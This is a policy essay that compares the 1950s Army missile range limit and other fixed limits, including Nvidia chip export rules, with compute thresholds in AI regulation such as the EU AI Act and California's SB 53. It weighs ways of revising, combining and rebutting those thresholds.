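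Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, she would control it the very next day. But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, more than a year after Nvidia began selling it. By then the chip's low processing score, about 15 percent of the H100's, mattered less. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, and much of the time a model takes to write an answer goes to fetching its parameters from memory. As developers used more computation for each answer, the H20 became valuable for running models, though it was still poor for training them. The processing score did not reflect this value because it did not include memory speed.

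The government soon reversed itself. In July 2025, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences for the H20. In August the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

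The Commerce Department put that decision into a rule in January 2026. It would consider licences for China case by case if a chip's processing score was below 21,000 and its memory ran at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 met both conditions, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Adding memory to the test corrected the gap that the H20 had shown, but the new processing limit was more than four times the old one. The old processing threshold of 4,800 still determined which chips needed a licence, and applications for those chips had a chance of approval only if they met the new limits.

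Nvidia sold chips that were under the limit, but some buyers broke the rules to get more powerful ones. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which were over the limit.

### Why some limits lasted longer

How long a limit lasts is a poor measure of its success, though it helps show what puts the limit under pressure. The South Korean guidelines lasted 42 years because the two governments changed the numbers in them several times. The cruiser limit kept the same number for almost fifteen years, but cruisers became larger and more numerous.

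Easy verification did not make these limits last. Anyone with the specifications could check an AI chip's link speed, but that limit lasted little more than a year. The cruiser limit lasted far longer, even though it had no inspections and Japan and Italy cheated on it for years. Good measurement prevents cheating, but it also lets a manufacturer work out exactly how far to trim a product. Inspectors would have made cheating harder for Japan and Italy, but they would not have stopped Nvidia, because its trimmed chips complied with the limit.

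The speed of technical change mattered more. A 10,000-ton cruiser was still a powerful ship in 1936, but a 2,000-MTOPS computer went from being a specialised machine to a desktop in a few years. How quickly the regulated party can change its product also matters. Cruisers took years to build, while Nvidia altered a chip in weeks. Technical change doesn't explain everything, since Army missiles had improved little between November 1956 and August 1957, when Eisenhower turned against the 200-mile limit.

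Exceptions had mixed effects. The aircraft and missile limits came from the same memorandum, but only the aircraft limits had a waiver clause. The Army could get its Caribous without arguing over the whole rule, and the 5,000-pound limit formally remained while the most important aeroplanes exceeded it. The Army had to go to the President for a longer-range missile, and he then objected to rigid ceilings in general. The clause wasn't the only difference between the two cases, though. Wolf notes that the Air Force was willing to let the Army take on more air support while the Air Force concentrated on nuclear weapons, and it cared more about keeping the Army out of long-range missiles.

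The regulated party's access to the rule-maker best fits the pattern across these cases. The Army could appeal to Wilson's superior, computer makers to Congress and the White House, and Nvidia to the President. South Korea, an ally facing a growing threat on its border, could raise the matter at every summit. In each case one government could loosen the limit, and eventually it did. Loosening the Washington treaty required the agreement of all five signatories, so a navy that disliked the cruiser limit had to persuade four rivals, cheat or leave. Japan both cheated and left.

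Six cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since fast-changing technology and well-connected companies tend to occur together. The table lists the 200-mile limit with the other five.

| Limit | Quantity and first number | Main response | Revisions | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army missiles, 1956 | Range: about 200 miles | Open lobbying | Apparent waiver for Pershing, January 1958 | 407 days to the waiver; no dated rescission known |
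| Army aircraft, 1956 | Empty weight: 5,000 lb for aeroplanes, 20,000 lb for helicopters | Lobbying, waivers and armed helicopters | Waivers for Caribou and Mohawk; division by aircraft type in 1966 | At most 5 years 4 months in practice |
| Treaty cruisers, 1922 | Displacement and guns: 10,000 tons, 8 inches | Building up to the limit; concealed overruns | Caps on totals in 1930; tighter limits on new ships in 1936 | Almost 15 years |
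| South Korean missiles, 1979 | Range and payload: 180 km, 500 kg | Lobbying; long-range cruise missiles | Loosened in 2001, 2012, 2017 and 2020 | 42 years; first range limit about 21 |
| Computer exports, 1996 version | Speed: 2,000 MTOPS for military users in the third group | Lobbying; clusters of small computers | Raised five times from 1999 to 2002 | About 10 years until a new unit replaced MTOPS |
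| AI chip exports, 2022 | Processing score and link speed: 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Chips designed just under the limits; smuggling | Redefined in October 2023; licensing eased in January 2026 | 375 days until the department announced the end of the link-speed test |

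## Does the argument from the missile limit to AI hold?

A critic of AI thresholds could turn the missile story into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The 200-mile limit was a fixed capability threshold.
2. It gave way because the number stayed fixed while missiles improved.
3. AI thresholds are like it in the respects that mattered.
4. So developers will game AI thresholds, and governments will reverse them, in the same way.

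Nobody appears to have published this argument, so the version above is a reconstruction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and does not mention the Wilson Memorandum. Writers on defence have used the memorandum for other purposes. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Missile Defense Roles and Responsibilities* (2022) includes it in a history of the services' roles in missile defence. Deveraux applies the quarrel over Jupiter to new technology in general, but blames vague wording for it and wants a central authority to assign responsibilities clearly. The critic draws nearly the opposite lesson, since the 200-mile limit was the clearest rule on Army missiles the services had yet had.

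### A threshold between services

Premise 1 is accurate but incomplete. Wilson set one number with no date for reviewing it, and range is a capability. But he was dividing work among services that all answered to him, and he had no objection to the United States owning a 1,500-mile missile. He barred the Army from planning to use Jupiter but let the Air Force operate it, which it eventually did. AI thresholds depend much less on who owns the product. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP faces the same presumption in the EU.

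Relaxing the missile limit therefore affected different people than relaxing a compute threshold would. When the Army got Pershing, the Air Force lost part of its claim to targets behind the front, but the country had not decided to do without such missiles. If a legislature raises a compute threshold, some models it once wanted examined no longer will be, and the public bears the risk.

Eisenhower could even have abolished the categories that the services were fighting over. According to a State Department summary of a meeting with McElroy on missile priorities, he said he would assign future missiles to the major field commands rather than to any existing service. In another conversation that the State Department published, he described missiles as separate from traditional air, ground and sea operations, and saw no reason for the Army or the Air Force to claim the field. A superior who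 controls both sides of a dispute can end it by reorganising them, but a legislator can't remove the danger of a capable AI model by deciding which company should have it.

The limit also banned the Army from planning to use longer-range missiles, whereas a developer that crosses a compute threshold can still train and sell its model if it does the required testing and reporting. The Army therefore had more to gain from overturning its limit than most developers have from overturning theirs.

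Finally, range is a result and training compute is an input. The missile equivalent of a compute threshold would be a limit on fuel. Suppose Wilson had capped the weight of fuel, and chemists then found a propellant that raised the exhaust speed from 2,200 to 2,500 metres per second. Range depends roughly on the square of that speed, so with everything else unchanged

new range ÷ old range = (2,500 ÷ 2,200)² ≈ 1.29

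If the limit had been on fuel, the Army could have lawfully built a missile that flew 29 percent farther on the same amount of fuel. A range limit would not allow this, because a missile that flies 258 miles exceeds a 200-mile limit however much fuel it burns.

Technical progress therefore affects the two rules differently. As missiles improved, the 200-mile limit looked too strict because more of what the Army could build exceeded it. A compute threshold can become too lenient and too broad at the same time, which did not happen to the missile limit. Better training methods allow more capable models below the threshold, while growth in the largest training runs brings more models over it.

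### Why the limit gave way

Some evidence supports premise 2. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998), reports that the planners warned in August 1956 that missiles would outgrow a range limit. The planners meant air-defence missiles, but their warning also fits Redstone well, since the Army asked a year later for a new fuel that would extend that missile's range to 400 or 500 miles.

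But no Redstone had flown that far with a warhead, so the improvement was still unproven. The Army had also wanted longer ranges for years without getting permission. At least five other things might explain why it succeeded in 1957: a poor proxy, a real military need, a sympathetic President, a new Secretary and Sputnik. One way to compare them is to ask whether the Army would still have had its missile approved by January 1958 without each one.

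Wilson's choice of range as the measure seems to have been a real cause of the dispute. If he had limited only the targets, a 500-mile missile based far to the rear would have complied, and the Army would have had nothing to appeal against. According to the State Department record, Eisenhower also objected on 16 August to taking away a good weapon for "the mere fact" of its range. However, a rule about targets would have been harder to enforce.

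Military need is a weaker explanation because the stated need kept changing. In 1955 planners at the Continental Army Command thought a 250-mile missile would make a 500-mile one unnecessary, though they also wanted a way to hit extremely distant targets. By July of that year, the Army's engineers were proposing 1,500 miles. Two years later the Army said it definitely needed 500. Placing launchers farther back was an advantage, but the 500-mile figure probably came as much from the range the new fuel could give Redstone.

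Without Eisenhower, the Army would probably have waited longer, because Wilson had publicly reaffirmed the limit that summer and only the President could overrule him. But Eisenhower did not champion Army missiles, as his doubts about Jupiter and his later remarks about the field commands show. He might well have refused the Army if its request had been less modest.

McElroy's arrival explains when the Army got its missile better than it explains why. Wilson had already recommended a new missile that might one day reach 500 miles, so the Army might have got much the same weapon under him, but more slowly.

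Sputnik's effect is easiest to see in the budget. On 5 December 1957 McElroy asked Eisenhower to agree to $1.26 billion in extra spending authority for the current year. According to the State Department record, the money would cover the Polaris programme, the dispersal of the Strategic Air Command, the detection of enemy missiles, and purchases of the intercontinental missile, Thor and Jupiter. The list does not include Pershing, the Army's successor to Redstone. Time's *Defense Retreat from Pessimism* reported that the United States needed IRBMs as fast as it could get them, and compared buying both Thor and Jupiter with building two types of heavy bomber in the Second World War. Sputnik did more for Jupiter than for Pershing, and Jupiter went to the Air Force, so Wilson's ban on the Army's use of IRBMs remained in place.

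Most likely, a badly chosen measure gave the Army a good argument, the President accepted it, and the new Secretary acted on it. Premise 2 leaves out all three steps. It also does not easily explain the aircraft limits, which were just as fixed and came from the same document but lasted about five years in practice.

The aircraft limits probably lasted longer partly because the Secretary could grant exceptions. The 1952 agreement had already let him adjust the 5,000-pound limit. Condit reports that in September 1956 General Twining insisted on keeping that figure but would accept specific exceptions as a concession to advancing technology. Twining wanted the Joint Chiefs to approve them, but Wilson gave that power to the Secretary. Condit records no similar offer for surface-to-surface missiles. A better version of premise 2 is therefore that the missile limit did not last because it measured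 the wrong thing and had no procedure for exceptions.

### If the number had been 500

In August 1957 the Army requested a range of 400 to 500 miles, and Pershing flew 460. Both would have complied with a 500-mile limit. The next Army missile known to have raised the question of compliance was Pershing II, whose advanced development the department authorised in March 1974. A 500-mile limit might therefore have lasted more than 17 years, even though it would have been as fixed as the 200-mile limit and missiles would have improved just as fast.

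Wilson could have found a precedent for that number in the Air Force's 1950 argument that ground-launched missiles became strategic beyond 500 miles.

A 500-mile limit would have done little for Wilson, though, because a launcher near the front could have fired deep into the area he wanted to leave to the Air Force. Jupiter would have been the only Army project above the limit, and his separate ruling on IRBMs already kept the Army from operating it. The Army might also have asked for 750 miles, as it had in the early 1950s.

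The level of a threshold can matter more than whether it is fixed. A compute threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP would cause no disputes for years because it would cover nobody. A threshold that lasts a long time may be too high to affect anyone.

### Likenesses and differences

Premise 3 needs a fair way to compare the cases, because an advocate can always find some resemblance. Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May devised one in *Thinking in Time* (1986), after studying how American leaders had misused history. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) explains their method. Decision-makers first sort what they believe into what they know, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they list its likenesses and differences. May advised further discussion if they could not name at least three of each. They also ask "Alexander's question", which is what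 new evidence would change a presumption.

In the missile case, the dates, how the 200-mile figure was derived and Eisenhower's opposition are known. It is unclear whether anyone formally withdrew the limit and how much Sputnik helped. The critic's argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the fixed number caused the failure and that AI companies will respond as the Army did.

| Feature | 200-mile limit | AI thresholds | Alike? |
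|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using a number | Earlier wording was too vague | Words such as "advanced" are hard to apply | Yes |
| Basis for the number | Two distances added together, with no study of alternatives | Mostly powers of ten near the compute of the largest models | Yes |
| Access to people in power | The Army could go to the President | Large companies can go to legislators and presidents | Yes |
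| Who proposed the number | The head of a rival service | Mostly officials and legislators, sometimes a company | Partly |
| Technical change | A new fuel promised at least twice the range | Better methods cut the compute an ability needs | Partly |
| Whom the rule binds | A service under the rule-maker's command | Private firms | No |
| What the number measures | A result | An input | No |
| What happens above it | The Army may not plan to use the missile | The developer must test and report | No |
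| Who can change it | The Secretary or the President | Legislatures for statutes, one official for executive rules | It depends |

The comparison meets May's standard, so it is worth discussing, but counting resemblances can't show which ones mattered. Access to people in power mattered a great deal in 1957, and the missile and AI cases are closely alike in that respect. The reason for using a number had no obvious effect on how long the missile limit lasted.

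According to NASA's outline of the uses of history, decision-makers should define their own objectives before they test an analogy. Wilson's main objective was to stop the services from paying twice for the same job, while the drafters of AI laws want to find models that may be dangerous. Two companies that test their models for the same danger may be duplicating work, but a safety regulator would usually welcome that.

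Whether a rival helped choose a limit deserves more weight than it usually gets. Quarles proposed a limit that restricted the Army but not the Air Force, so General Taylor had good reason to see it as a competitor's attempt to weaken the Army. Hatz describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

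The closest AI parallel is Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, combined with a revenue or spending test. Unlike Quarles's limit, it would bind the organisation that proposed it. A large company can still gain from a rule that binds everybody if its smaller competitors struggle more with the cost, though Anthropic's financial test would exempt the smallest. Anthropic's stake in the rule is a reason to check the number independently, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

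### Executive orders and statutes

The missile limit and some AI rules are most alike in how easily the government can change them. Wilson issued the limit on his own authority. He or his successor could relax it without asking Congress, and the Army could not sue Wilson.

American executive rules on AI are similarly easy to change. Trump ended Biden's reporting threshold on his first day in office. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also revoked some of Biden's restrictions on how national security agencies use AI. That same month, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order authorised the National Security Agency to decide when a system becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily submit these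 systems for government review before release. Because this threshold depends on the agency's judgement, the agency could presumably change it even more easily than Wilson could change the missile limit.

Statutes are harder to undo. To repeal California's SB 53, legislators would have to pass another law and get the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto. European legislators reopened the AI Act in 2026 and left the 10²⁵ presumption in place. A regulator who stopped applying a statute might also have to defend that decision in court. But a judge can suspend a law quickly, and Congress could override several state laws at once. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws where they overlap with it.

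Premise 3 is therefore fairly strong for a threshold in an executive order and weak for one in a statute. But a president can repeal an order for reasons unrelated to the number, so even in the case of executive orders, the premise doesn't show that a fixed threshold is at fault. The slowness of changing statutes is also a drawback, because it keeps bad numbers in place as well as good ones.

### How much of the conclusion survives?

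The critic's conclusion that developers will game AI thresholds would not follow even if all three premises were true. The Army lobbied to change the limit, but there is little sign that it designed missiles to fit just under 200 miles and no good evidence that it hid one with a longer range. A company that behaved "in the same way" would obey the threshold while asking the President to change it. Nvidia's chips are much better evidence of gaming, since the company redesigned them to fall just below a legal limit.

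The prediction of reversal fits the history better, but the Army seems to have received a waiver for one missile, and the rule barring it from operating IRBMs stayed in force for years. The AI equivalent would be an exemption for one model, with the threshold still applying to the others.

There is also the problem of generalising from a single case. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raise it about early nuclear history, and that Ord warns that history offers no direct counterfactuals. A little probability shows how serious it is. Suppose that before looking at any case, someone thinks every failure rate for fixed thresholds, from 0 to 100 percent, is equally likely. After seeing one threshold fail, the probability that the true rate is below *p* is

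probability = *p*²

The middle 95 percent of the possibilities runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 16 to 99 percent, so one failure rules out very little. Even this calculation favors the critic, because it treats the missile limit as a random pick, when people tend to remember it because it failed.

A single case can still show what is possible, though not how often it happens. The missile limit shows that a threshold can fail quickly even when the rule-maker has full authority and everyone knows about the main project it restricts. It also shows that drafters may adopt a number after hearing how it will go wrong.

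Alexander's question suggests what evidence would strengthen the critic's case. A document from late 1957 showing that the department gave up on range limits because missiles were improving too fast would support premise 2. The best evidence for the claim about gaming would be a company's internal plan to cut a training run from, say, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9 × 10²⁴ to escape the EU's duties, which would be stronger evidence about AI developers than anything the Army did.

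### Three readings

A skeptic of numerical thresholds can point out that Wilson had unusual advantages. He commanded the service he was restricting, controlled its budget and didn't have to negotiate with foreign governments. The Army had publicly accepted the decision, and the Defense Department knew about the Army's main missile projects. If a numerical limit failed within fourteen months under those conditions, an AI threshold should do worse against private companies whose technology changes faster and whose records outsiders can't see.

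The conditions that made the missile limit easy to enforce also made it easy to relax. The Army had to persuade one President, who could then press one Secretary, while a company that wants to change the EU's threshold has to deal with several institutions and 27 member states. So we can't assume that a rule will fall sooner because it is harder to enforce.

On a more favourable reading, the quick revision shows that the system worked, and a mistake so easily corrected was not a serious failure. Wilson had stopped an expensive argument over who would operate IRBMs, and the words "at this time" suggested that he might revisit the decision. The Army then made a specific case for a shorter-range missile, and within fourteen months of the order it had permission to start. It had already begun a feasibility study, so the limit probably delayed its work by less than fourteen months.

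The result was reasonable, but the process depended on luck. The Army needed a President with a personal interest in missiles, and even his support did not persuade Wilson for two months. Nobody defined what evidence would justify an exception, and apparently nobody wrote down a new limit.

Appeals like the Army's also tend to be for looser rules, since the people with the strongest motive to complain usually want them. That suited the missile limit, which was too strict. But a compute threshold may need to come down as training methods improve, and few companies have an interest in asking for that. Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold than the American one is an exception, but a regulator can't count on such proposals.

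Finally, the two cases may be too different to teach us anything. Wilson was settling a quarrel inside one department, over weapons that took years to build, and his rule had nothing to do with making them safe. AI laws regulate private companies, use an input as their measure and mostly don't forbid the product. Hatz adds that AI changes so quickly that the most relevant analogy may shift before researchers finish studying it.

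Hatz nevertheless defends analogies between quite different technologies. In the works Hatz reviewed, nuclear history supplied concepts, warnings about what had failed and bolder ideas than people would otherwise have considered. None of these uses requires close similarity. In Donato's account of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a moral comparison with Pearl Harbor helped persuade President Kennedy against a surprise air strike on Cuba in 1962, even though the two attacks would have differed in many ways. His advisers dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

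That is a fair answer to the claim that differences make an analogy worthless, but it is weaker evidence that analogies improve policy. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so a writer who studied the comparison and concluded that it taught nothing would probably not have been among the 43. The review shows how scholars use the nuclear analogy, but not whether the policies they recommend turn out better.

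People can also keep using an analogy because it is convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly, then relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly because AI researchers already share that field's basic ideas. It sets aside other comparisons because using several frameworks would fragment its argument. Relying on one familiar comparison may make a paper easier to read, but people are least likely to check a comparison they already know.

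The missile case is more useful for raising questions than for making predictions. It gives a legislator good reason to ask who proposed a threshold, whether the proposer would be bound by it, and how a developer could get an exception, but the answers have to come from the AI rule itself.

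## Ways to write a threshold that can be revised

Wilson's memorandum let the Secretary grant exceptions for aircraft but not for missiles, and it set no date or procedure for reviewing either limit. People who draft AI rules mostly expect their thresholds to go out of date, and several have included a way to change them. However, companies and governments could use a procedure meant for correcting a bad threshold to press for one that suits them.

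### Powers to update and duties to review

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts by itself under a power granted in an earlier law. The European Parliament and the member states can't rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Commission could therefore change the threshold in much less time than it took to pass the Act.

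The Commission had not updated the threshold by December 2026. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it would tell national governments in September about its plan for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

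In a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. They thought 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 77 models above 10²⁵ and 24 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026.

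By contrast, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must take into account, including any federal definition and the views of companies and academics. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These last three considerations favour compute over any test of what a model can do, so the reviews may well recommend another compute threshold.

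The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due in January 2027. In August, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then adopt. An ordinary California statute takes effect on the January after it passes, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally become law in January 2028 at the earliest. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold will by then be another year behind them.

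An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly (2025), lawmakers removed that power as part of a set of changes "to address opposition concerns". A reasonable argument for the removal is that an elected legislature should decide whom a law binds. But it left California with a deadline and no power to revise the definition by regulation, whereas the EU has a power to revise its threshold but no deadline for using it. A better rule might require the responsible official to publish, by a fixed date, either a new number or reasons for keeping the old one.

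Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year. At four- to fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles between reviews (√4 = 2 and √5 ≈ 2.2), so a regulator would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. They warn that a developer could time its training runs around predictable reviews, or release information just before one to influence the result. On balance, they prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

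Such a body needs experts, but the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models, was still working out its initial tasks when it met in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

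### A number that moves by formula

A formula can change the threshold without anyone having to make a decision, but the drafter first has to choose whether it will raise or lower the threshold. The main reason to raise a compute threshold is that the largest models keep growing, and the main reason to lower it is that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

Suppose the EU had adjusted its threshold every December since negotiators agreed on the Act in 2023. To track the largest models, it could have multiplied the number by five each year. To track efficiency, it could have divided it by three, an assumed rate that is lower than most recent estimates. After *t* years the two formulas give

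rising threshold = 10²⁵ × 5ᵗ

falling threshold = 10²⁵ ÷ 3ᵗ

| December | Rising threshold (FLOP) | Falling threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years the thresholds differ by a factor of 15³, or 3,375. The moving thresholds would also have reclassified models that had not changed. Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's fixed threshold but would have dropped below the rising one in December 2024. Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the fixed threshold but would have been above the falling one from the same month.

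The rising threshold suits a rule meant to have officials examine the newest and most capable models, since last year's models should drop out as larger ones appear. If the rule is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, the falling threshold fits better. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 could give dangerous help with a weapon, one with the same ability in 2026 would be just as dangerous, even if it took only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

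Existing laws don't make clear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep up with the state of the art, which suggests raising the number, but it cites algorithmic improvements as a possible reason for a change, which suggests lowering it. California's reviewers must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". But SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes defined by a fixed amount of harm, and the existence of larger models in 2028 won't make a model that could cause that harm in 2026 any safer. A legislator who cares about both the frontier and this fixed level of harm could use two thresholds, a rising one for the most demanding duties and a falling one for basic duties such as reporting incidents.

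Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also expects the American threshold of 10²⁶ to rise, so that it affects only a few systems.

A formula with a fixed growth rate can set the threshold too high. By December 2026 the rising threshold in the example is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts only zero to five models above even 10²⁷ by then. A regulator could instead tie the number to the largest model trained so far. If the rule covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute, the median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year until 2028. The regulator's workload would then be fairly steady, although the forecast's 90 percent interval for 2028 runs from 7 to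 35.

The problem with this version is that one company's training run changes everyone else's duties. Suppose the largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then reveals a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and a rival's model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ becomes exempt. Companies also choose when to reveal their runs, and Erben and colleagues warn that they could time this strategically. They suggest that a trend across many models would be more robust than a single record.

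A falling threshold has a different flaw because it would also apply to old models. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 matches one trained with 27 times as much in 2023. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 is no more capable in 2026, when the falling threshold would start to cover it. The law could avoid this by applying the threshold for the year in which each model was trained, but the threshold would still cover many more small developers. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is closer to recent estimates, the threshold would fall to 10²² FLOP after three years, a tenth of the figure the EU uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

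A threshold set at a fixed level of danger can still need revising because, as Erben and colleagues point out, society adapts. If companies use AI to repair their software, for instance, a model that was once dangerous to them may become fairly harmless, and the threshold should then go up.

### Several tests, and a chance to rebut

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what a legislator cares about and what somebody can measure. Using several measures can ease the compromise, but the result depends heavily on whether a model has to meet all of the tests or only one. Suppose a compute test and a capability test each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly cover 10 percent of harmless ones, with independent errors. A rule that covers only models meeting both tests would miss 36 percent of dangerous models and wrongly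 cover 1 percent of harmless ones, while a rule that covers models meeting either test would miss 4 percent and wrongly cover 19 percent.

| Rule covers a model if it meets | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| The compute test | 20% | 10% |
| Both tests | 36% | 1% |
| Either test | 4% | 19% |

A rule that applies only when a model meets both of two tests covers fewer developers, but misses more dangerous models, than a rule that applies when a model meets either. SB 1047 required both a large amount of compute and a high training cost. These measure much the same thing, so the cost test would probably have made little difference at first. It would have mattered more later, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP gets cheaper as chips improve.

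Less closely related tests add more information. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes two triggers for the EU, one based on what a model can do and one based on safety benchmarks, but notes that these benchmarks are still developing. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* would also measure how widely people use a model, which would cover harms such as bias that can become serious through scale even if the model is unremarkable.

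A rebuttable presumption like the EU's applies its tests in sequence. Compute comes first because it is easy to measure, and the developer can then contest the result with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. Under such a procedure, the Army could have argued in August 1957 that its 500-mile missile served the purpose Wilson allowed, without challenging range limits in general.

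However, the EU's two-week notification deadline starts when a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold, which Erben and colleagues think usually happens shortly before training begins. At that point there is no model to test. The provider could compare its design with existing models, but better evidence is not available until months later.

A right to rebut also corrects mistakes in only one direction, because developers have good reason to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless but none to argue that one below it is dangerous. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel's slow start matters because its alerts are one way to identify dangerous models that the threshold misses.

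Industry has asked for a capability route too. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now and calls for a capability-based alternative beside it. It acknowledges that benchmarks alone can't yet provide legal certainty, because they saturate and go out of use so quickly. If the developer can choose between the two routes, though, it will choose the one that exempts its model.

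### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier rules should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. Their Carnegie paper proposes a test based on yearly AI spending.

This design avoids most of the problems of counting training compute. A company's accounts include the cost of all its models, even if each stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, along with the cost of reinforcement learning, failed experiments and the computation that models use to answer questions. Regulators also don't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, which Erben and colleagues call increasingly ambiguous. A company trigger can also support duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security against theft or protection for employees who report problems.

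An obvious objection is that a small company may build a dangerous model. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments, so DeepSeek certainly spent much more in total, but a company that copied its published methods could skip some of that work. The findings in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that California may need more legislation then.

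A spending test would also cover some harmless companies, such as a retailer that spends heavily on software to predict what its customers will buy. Combining the test with a low compute threshold would exclude the retailer, but it would bring back some of the work of counting compute.

Thresholds set in money go out of date as well. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a company can buy four times as much after four years without spending more, and stay exempt. A company could also stay exempt by dividing its research among several firms. SB 53 guards against this by counting the revenue of affiliates, though a looser partnership might still be exempt.

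Lobbying can also change a threshold based on a company's size. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, less than two months later, the bill's figure was $500 million, another change made in response to opposition. The increase may have been sensible, but it meant that a developer earning $300 million a year would not have to publish a risk plan, as the July text would have required.

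### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

A capability threshold can name a dangerous ability and require certain safeguards before a developer goes further with a model that has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks of this kind, beginning with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version of that policy required Anthropic to guard a model more strictly against theft and misuse if the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts abilities into levels such as "high" and "critical", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels".

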